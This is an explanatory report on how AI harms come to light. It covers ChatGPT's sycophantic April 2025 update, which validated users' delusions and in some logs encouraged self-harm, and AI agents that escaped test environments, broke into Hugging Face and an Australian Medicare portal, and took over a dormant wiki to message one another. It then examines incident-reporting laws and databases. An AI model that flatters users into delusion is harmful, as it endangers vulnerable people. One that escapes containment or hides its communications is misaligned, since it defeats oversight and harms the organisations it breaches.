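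OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, already covered suicide and self-harm in its standard safety tests, but did not add psychosis and mania (a state of extreme energy and overconfidence) until October 2025. A psychiatrist had warned of the danger in a medical journal 26 months earlier.

### From one psychiatrist's warning to the courts

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, tried ChatGPT soon after its launch in November 2022 and had a gut feeling that it could be risky for people prone to delusions. He set out the concern in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. As Dolan (2025) recounts in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, Østergaard argued that it is confusing to talk to something that seems alive when one knows it is a machine, and that this could set off psychosis in vulnerable people, especially if the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. He had no verified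 cases, so he made up examples, such as a user who thinks a foreign spy agency is watching through the chatbot.

Users and especially their relatives then wrote to the professor about similar experiences, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. They had found someone to report to, but he could neither see ChatGPT's records nor change the chatbot.

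| Date | Months after the warning | Event |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 0 | Østergaard's editorial |
| April 2025 | 20 | OpenAI releases and withdraws an over-flattering update |
| May–June 2025 | 21–22 | Press coverage of chatbot delusions surges |
| August 2025 | 24 | A support group starts collecting reports; the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | 25 | The US Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to provide information |
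| October 2025 | 26 | OpenAI publishes estimates and adds safety tests |
| November 2025 | 27 | Seven more lawsuits; first results from Danish hospital records |
| December 2025 | 28 | 42 US attorneys general demand safeguards from chatbot companies |
| June 2026 | 34 | Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI |
| October 2026 | 38 | Eight more states sue |

The press investigated individual cases when no official body was doing so. Reporters needed no legal power to read a user's whole conversation and check it with the family. Dolan retells a *New York Times* story about Eugene Torres, an accountant who spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT. The chatbot allegedly encouraged him to stop taking his medication and told him he could fly if he fully believed it. Monthly views of Østergaard's editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. But reporters choose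 striking stories, and a burst of coverage can itself prompt more reports.

Doctors were slower to publish. In a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), the psychiatrist moved "from guesswork to emerging cases" and called for case reports, interviews with patients and controlled experiments. One difficulty is that patients may mention using a chatbot without revealing what they tell it, as *The Parallel Consultation* points out.

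Lawsuits came later still, but courts, unlike journalists or doctors, can order a company to hand over conversations and internal warnings. The suits mostly concern the gravest cases and often start long after the harm. In July 2026, for example, *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) reported a new suit alleging that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who had died by suicide the previous year.

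The eight states that sued in October 2026 argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young users go further than those of many competitors, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, but they have put the problem before officials who can demand changes.

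### How the flattering update got through

Chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made this much worse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

The company had used four kinds of checks:

- Fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The results generally looked good.
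- Safety tests, mostly on whether malicious users could get dangerous help, along with questions about suicide and health.
- Conversations with experienced in-house testers. Some said the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on the list of things to look for.
- An A/B test, in which a small group of users received the new model so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with other users'. They seemed to like it.

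OpenAI had to choose between the good scores and the testers' doubts, and it released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped make the model more flattering. It then tested whether users liked the result. People who enjoy flattery would approve both times, and someone with a growing delusion may be among the most satisfied users.

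OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so this known fault still reached users.

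OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising almost anything, even delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was in use for about five days. At the time, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

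OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and tell users more about each change. It also said it would block a release over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. That last promise matters most, because it would have stopped the April update. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since they don't hear the testers' doubts unless OpenAI publishes them.

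Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o did not end the wider problem, because that version could also encourage delusions. Newer OpenAI models have done so too.

### What 560,000 people a week means

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 27 October, OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. It gave percentages only. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. Together these give:

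- Possible signs of psychosis or mania: 0.07% × 800 million = 560,000 people
- Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent: 0.15% × 800 million = 1.2 million people

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

These are counts of people whom software flagged, and the software makes mistakes. OpenAI itself warns that to catch enough of the rare real cases, it has to accept some false alarms. Suppose 400,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, the software detects 80% of them, and it wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 other users:

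(400,000 × 0.8) + (799,600,000 × 0.0003) ≈ 320,000 + 240,000 = 560,000

The total matches OpenAI's, but 43% of the people flagged were flagged wrongly, and the software missed another 80,000 people it should have flagged. Slightly different definitions could produce a very different estimate.

Even a perfect count for a single week would not show how many people became ill or got worse because of ChatGPT. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, so 800 million users would include about 2.7 million people with the condition if they were typical of the world population. Many of them would have had symptoms that week without a chatbot, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already unwell.

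Only OpenAI could have produced even these rough figures, because it has both the conversations and the total number of users. Hospitals see the people who seek treatment and support groups hear from those who find them, but neither knows how many people use ChatGPT without trouble. But OpenAI does not know which users later went to hospital, and it wrote the definitions of a crisis and of a good answer itself.

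The company could learn more about cause from an experiment it has already run. The A/B test in April 2025 gave some users the flattering model and others the old one. If OpenAI still has the conversations, it could apply its newer detection software to both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14%, it would need this many people in each:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0007 + 0.0014) ÷ 0.0007² ≈ 34,000

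That is a small number for a service with 500 million users. The result would need careful interpretation, because people might simply talk more openly about strange beliefs to a chatbot that agrees with them. It would still be better evidence than another percentage, and an outside researcher could not get it without OpenAI's help.

OpenAI also reported progress. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, its automated grading rated 92% of the updated GPT-5's answers as acceptable, compared with 27% for the August version. Clinicians found a more modest gain when they compared the updated model with GPT-4o, with 39% fewer undesirable answers, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. An independent study in *JAMA Psychiatry* also found some improvement in newer versions, but every version it tested often responded badly to psychotic statements,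 according to NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*.

### What researchers know about cause and scale

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of how these conversations go wrong. The researchers analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. They used a language model to label each message and checked a sample by hand. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21% of its messages. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation typically lasted more than twice as long as it otherwise would have.

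The 19 users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. This shows that chatbots can worsen a crisis, but not how often they do, because the researchers selected logs that contained delusions. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, but those with GPT-5 also contained sycophancy and delusions.

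*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covered more people in less detail, using 185 reports that the Human Line Project, a Montreal support group, collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports (55%) described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. A third of all the reports mentioned a relationship breaking down, and 17% mentioned a lost job. Four relatives or friends described a death by suicide. The clinicians often disagreed about whether a short account described a delusion, and nobody could verify the reports.

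Relatives, partners and friends wrote 90 of the 185 reports. They were far more likely than users to say that the person using the chatbot had lost insight, meaning the ability to recognise that something was wrong. A "report a problem" button inside the chatbot would therefore miss many of the worst cases, because these users do not think they have anything to report.

Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. The flattering update fell in that period but lasted only five days. OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a memory of earlier conversations that April, and more people were using chatbots. Morrin and colleagues treat their findings as a preliminary signal, in the sense drug regulators use the term.

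For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Østergaard's group searched the hospital records of 53,974 psychiatric patients in central Denmark from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found a mention in the notes of 126 patients. In 38 cases the notes were compatible with harm, most often worse delusions, while 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

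The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, which matches OpenAI's percentage only by coincidence. Doctors had not routinely asked about chatbots, so the true number could be much higher. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was seeing "the tip of the iceberg". But a note that links a chatbot to a delusion does not prove that the patient would have been well without the chatbot.

A survey can include people who never see a doctor. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25. Among those who had used AI chatbots, 241 had a raised risk of psychosis according to a screening questionnaire.

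| | Raised risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Used a chatbot several times a day | 22% | 10% |
| Regarded a chatbot as a therapist | 46% | 22% |
| Said they had found hidden truths about the world through AI | 18% | 4% |

Buck and Maheux surveyed each participant only once, so they could not tell whether heavy chatbot use increases the risk, people at risk seek out chatbots, or loneliness leads to both.

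Sceptics can point out that little of the literature contains new data. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers seven articles on "AI psychosis", six of them purely conceptual. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce delusions but not establish that it causes or worsens psychosis. In one of the few detailed case reports, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient had also taken drugs, and the doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors.

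Chatbots also help people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders fell more among people using a therapy chatbot than among those on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, and the trial did not test general chatbots like ChatGPT. But *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used such chatbots for their mental health, and many of them may have no therapist to turn to. Chatbots that refuse to discuss mental health could leave these people worse off.

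The logs are strong evidence that chatbots sometimes strengthen a delusion that is already forming. We do not yet know whether they often cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Companies do not need to settle that question before training chatbots not to reinforce delusions, such as a user's belief that they are a prophet.

### Who collects reports now

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven chatbot companies to explain, among other things, how they monitor for harm before and after release. The FTC can demand this information without accusing a company of anything. Such orders can reveal what companies already know, but this was a single round of questions and did not give families a place to report harm. DLA Piper (2025) noted that such inquiries often take years to produce a public report.

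California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at recognising them. The count will leave out users who have delusions but never mention suicide.

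Clinicians have little data on chatbot harms. In October 2025, contributors to Psychiatric Times knew of no systematic monitoring, and a year later Morrin and colleagues had no surveillance data. A doctor can publish a case report, but publication takes months and the company that makes the chatbot may never see it. A shared register could record the chatbot and version, the hours of use, any earlier illness and, with the patient's consent, the conversation.

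The Human Line Project is the nearest thing to such a register. Relatives as well as users can fill in its form, which covers every company's chatbot and lets people describe what happened in their own words. It has supplied data for the studies by Morrin and Moore. But it is a small charity that depends on people finding its website, and it cannot inspect a model or order changes to it.

OpenAI now tests new models for emotional reliance and for how they respond to signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. These tests are voluntary, and the company can change them. Moore and colleagues want companies to go further and share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody was hurt. These near misses might show which conversations turn dangerous before someone loses a job or dies.

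### Whether the next harm would surface sooner

If another update encouraged delusions, OpenAI would probably notice within days or weeks. It has tests and detection software for them, reporters and lawyers know what to ask, and families have somewhere to write. Slow changes would be harder to catch. Østergaard and other clinicians argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that users drift into crisis over days or weeks, so a test of single replies can miss the danger. OpenAI has also started testing long conversations, using scenarios based on failures it already knows about.

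A different kind of harm could still go unnoticed for years. Suppose chatbots tend to side with whoever is typing, and some couples separate after each partner has spent months asking one for advice. Neither partner would think of reporting the chatbot. California would not count the case, a psychiatrist might never meet the couple, and OpenAI's software would find nothing if nobody had set it to detect failing relationships. The company could choose to search its conversations for new patterns, but it still would not learn of the divorce.

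Doctors and therapists could shorten the delay by routinely asking patients whether they use a chatbot and what for. In the Danish records, only 126 of nearly 54,000 patients, or about 0.2%, had a note mentioning a chatbot. The records begin shortly before ChatGPT's launch, which explains part of the gap with the surveys, but many patients probably used chatbots without anyone recording it. Asking takes a minute, and the answers would let researchers compare users with non-users when the next unexplained problem appears.

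## AI agents that broke into outside systems: incident reporting laws tested

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. Its developer can log everything it does, and an organisation it breaks into may keep logs too. These intrusions should therefore be among the easier AI incidents to detect and report, unlike a delusion that develops in a private chat, which may have no witness except the user.

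In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organisations' systems, often during tests. California and the EU already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. But the public heard about the intrusions only from independent researchers, government testers, the developers and the breached companies, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

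### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models got out of the test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* recounts. DW reported that the company could tell an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion, and that its co-founder Clement Delangue suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated. On 21 July, five days after the announcement, OpenAI confirmed that the models were its own (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber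 Evaluation* (2026)).

OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Weeks before the breach, the company had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). If someone had collected and compared these near misses, OpenAI might have tightened its controls in time. GovAI says that the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions open.

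### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case took much longer to become public. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs it in detail from documents tabled in parliament in November. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

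| Date in Australia, 2026 | Days after the intrusion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | 88 | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office has learned of the incident |
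| 24 September | 97 | The prime minister makes it public |

OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security flaws, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026) and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). That fairly describes the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. But the government also took nine days to pass the news from the mailbox to the prime minister's office. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026).

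More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. It found the intrusion only when it later reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten that part of the delay, so a law would also have to require developers to check their agents' activity during runs or soon afterwards.

OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a complete account, but it has since apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. This case also shows that preliminary findings can be wrong. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. In a later public account, summarised by Bot Mutiny, it said the model had retrieved some. An early notice is still better than a late one, as long as the company labels it as provisional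 and is required to correct any errors.

People also disagree about whether the agent hacked the portal. The news site The Record found signs that the portal may have offered guests some of the access the agent used, and Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the site the question was still unclear. Outsiders cannot settle the question because neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's activity logs. A reporting duty that applied only to proven hacks would have given OpenAI a reason to delay reporting.

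The same review found activity at three other Australian agencies. OpenAI told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September, and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. It considered the institute's case below its disclosure threshold because the access seemed consistent with public access, although the agents had also tried and failed to get past access controls. OpenAI's account includes no other explanation of the threshold.

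### Gemini, a German wiki and RubyGems

Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies while an outside lab was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google told the public almost two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. Newspapers can force companies to answer questions only about incidents they have already heard of.

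Outside researchers uncovered two further OpenAI incidents. In the spring, the company's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to message one another, writing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Neither OpenAI nor the EU's AI Office had detected it through monitoring.

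The second case involved RubyGems, an online registry where programmers share software. On 11 September researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A week later, a European Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had not formally reported it (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

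Accounts of the wiki case conflict. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it either, while The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report. The confirmation is better evidence because it comes from a named official. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was late.

### California's threshold

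California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days after discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
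- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. To count as catastrophic, the risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

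GovAI reports that state officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold. Their conclusion fits the definition, because OpenAI's models escaped its control but nobody was hurt. The fourth kind of incident comes closest, but a model can leave a test environment without deceiving its developer, and the state would also have to show that the behaviour raised the risk of a catastrophe. The legislature based most of the definition on the harm an incident causes, so a developer can lose control of a model without having to tell the state.

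New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will shorten the deadline to 72 hours when they take effect at the start of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, the laws use essentially the same definition, and no known breakout has clearly met it. The shorter deadline will therefore not affect most incidents like those of 2026.

A wider definition could have made a large difference in the Medicare case. If each rule had applied from 12 August, when OpenAI recorded the incident, the deadlines would have been as follows. The EU rule comes from the code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed.

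| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline | Days before OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | 24 |
| California | 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

Even then, the report would have gone to California's emergency services office under SB 53 and to the AI Office under the EU code. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, needed the information first because it had to repair the system. A duty to notify the affected organisation directly, at a working address for its security team, would have helped Services Australia more than a faster report to a foreign regulator.

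No federal law clearly fills the gap in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main law against hacking, requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access. Fischer and Presta point out that this is hard to prove when an AI system acted by itself.

### Why lawyers dispute the EU duty

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the code of practice, they have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Article 73 sets separate deadlines for hiring tools and other high-risk systems.

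OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. One dispute is whether the intrusion caused the kind of harm the law covers. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance does not bind the courts. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

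The other dispute is about the AI Act's research exemption. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that a company has not yet put on the market or into service, although testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one it had never released. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already available in Europe. OpenAI cannot easily claim the exemption for that model.

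The exemption matters more when every model involved is internal, as in the Medicare case. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argued that the exemption could not create a "regulatory black hole" once an agent leaves a controlled environment.

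Uuk's reading fits the law's purpose better. The exemption spares researchers paperwork while a model can affect only the laboratory, but an outside organisation suffers the same intrusion whether or not the developer plans to sell the model. Still, a court could find that a company that tried to contain its test never intended any real-world testing. Lawmakers could settle this by stating that the duty applies as soon as a model acts on someone else's system.

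The RubyGems case is harder for the regulator. If the agents only fetched public files, OpenAI probably had nothing to report. If they looked for a flaw to exploit and failed, that was a near miss, which Article 55 does not clearly cover. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly and reporting only its most serious incidents.

### The AI Office's steps up to December

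The AI Office published a template for these incident reports in November 2025, but could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. By early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, according to MLex. On 9 October the experts who advise it on the AI Act held a special meeting about models that escape control (European Commission's *AI scientific panel*).

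*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had provided voluntarily to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission can fine a company for supplying incomplete information as well as for breaking the main rules.

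On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, and other outlets repeated this. Officials were asking questions about the incidents, which is investigating in the everyday sense, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January.

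The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, was therefore too pessimistic when he told MLex that fines were the AI Office's strongest tool and that it could not remove a model from the European market. But withdrawal would have done little in these cases, because some of the models were never on the market. To prevent a repeat, the office would have to change how companies contain and monitor their internal models.

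The AI Office also has few people for this work. Only 40 of its 140 staff dealt with AI safety when a member of the European Parliament asked about its capacity (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). People who work with AI providers can report suspected violations to the office through a secure whistleblower tool, and anyone can complain about an AI system that it supervises, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Both channels are for reporting alleged breaches of the law, but a researcher who finds thousands of strange posts on an abandoned wiki may not know whether anybody broke the law.

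### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara and published on 18 September, asks lawmakers in the EU and the American states to make seven changes:

1. Require developers to report near misses. OpenAI would have had to disclose the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion, provided it had recognised them.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would remove most of the argument about the research exemption.
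3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR needed OpenAI's permission, whereas accident investigators in other fields have legal powers.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face had to guess whose agent had attacked it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve. OpenAI could reconstruct the June intrusion in August because it still had the records.
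6. Try out safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would probably make the biggest immediate difference, because it brings the incidents of 2026 under the law without requiring a new institution. The fourth is technically the hardest, because a developer can label its agents' traffic, but the labels are least dependable when an agent does something the developer did not authorise. A more robust method might be to let a victim send its logs to each large developer and require the developer to search its own records for a match within a fixed time.

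Companies have taken some voluntary steps. In September OpenAI published an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster, and six companies signed a White House accord promising controls and audits. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also calls for timely notice to the right people. But a company can still decide for itself which incidents cross its threshold, as OpenAI did with the Australian health institute.

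### How aviation collects near misses

An American pilot who makes a dangerous mistake has a good reason to report it. Since 1976 the space agency NASA has run a confidential reporting system on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them. It works in this way:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or crew member describes the event to NASA, which cannot punish anyone.
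2. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone the person to ask for missing details.
3. They remove the names and send back a slip that proves the person reported.
4. If they see an urgent hazard, they warn the FAA or the airport without revealing the source.
5. The report, without names, goes into a database that anyone can search.

The limited immunity does not cover accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it normally waives the penalty if the pilot reported the mistake within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no other violation in the past five years. NASA knows who the reporter is until it has finished asking questions, which avoids the main weakness of anonymous reports, that nobody can follow them up.

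An incident reporting system for AI could let an engineer who notices an agent trying to get past a website's access controls report it without the employer's approval. Unlike a whistleblower, the engineer would describe the event without having to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which presents nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, counts near misses as incidents and discusses the difference between systems run by regulators and those run by other agencies. Having an agency other than the regulator run the system seems especially valuable here, because engineers may hesitate to write to an office that can fine their employer billions.

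Confidentiality would be harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same route. Only a few companies build the most advanced agents, so a report about an agent that attacked a model-sharing platform would immediately reveal which company built it. The scheme could still conceal which employee made the report and publish lessons from several incidents together.

### Trivial reports, lawsuits and security leaks

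Developers can object that near-miss reporting would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, so the rules should require less detail about failed attempts than about successful ones. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million contained an attempt to get past an access control, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. An official who spent two hours on each would need about 50 weeks to read them. A developer could instead report within days when an agent enters an outside system, and otherwise send a monthly count of failed attempts by type, along with the number of runs. The regulator could then use any sudden rise in the rate to decide where to investigate.

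The threat of lawsuits is a stronger objection because, as with New York's bias audits, it gives companies a reason to disclose as little as possible. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, suggests safe harbours to reduce this threat, and a deposit that developers would get back in stages as they take part in good faith. The deposit would have to be very large to influence a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so regulators would probably also need fines for failing to report.

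A report can also reveal a weakness before anyone has repaired it. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready, and Services Australia was still strengthening its defences five days after the email. That risk is a good reason to delay publication by days or weeks and to leave technical details out of the public version. It does not justify a delay in telling the affected organisation, which cannot begin repairs until it knows.

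Safe harbours could also protect careless companies. Aviation schemes limit this risk by excluding deliberate violations and accidents and by requiring prompt reports. An AI scheme could copy those conditions. It could stop a regulator from using a prompt report as grounds for a fine while leaving victims free to sue over the intrusion itself. A company that had ignored earlier warnings would lose the protection. On those terms, OpenAI would have had trouble claiming protection for the Hugging Face intrusion, because of the signs it had missed, and could not have claimed it for the Medicare portal intrusion, because it waited 29 days to report.

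## Public incident databases: what shared records catch and miss

Mengesha and colleagues point out that officials who receive a company's AI incident report under EU or Californian law do not have to publish it. Public incident databases are open to everyone and cover every kind of AI system in any country, but they rely mainly on news stories, so an incident usually has to reach the press before it is recorded.

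### Who fills them and who pays

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents, and just 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of its submissions. Most of them submit stories they happen to have read, while some use keyword alerts or translation software to search the foreign press. Human editors check each submission and write a short, neutral summary. The editors record allegations without judging whether they are true, according to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026).

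The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that is almost entirely automatic. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
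3. The models classify each article separately. If the articles about an event disagree, the most common answer wins.
4. Another model writes a summary from three articles in leading outlets, and checks whether the monitor already lists the event.

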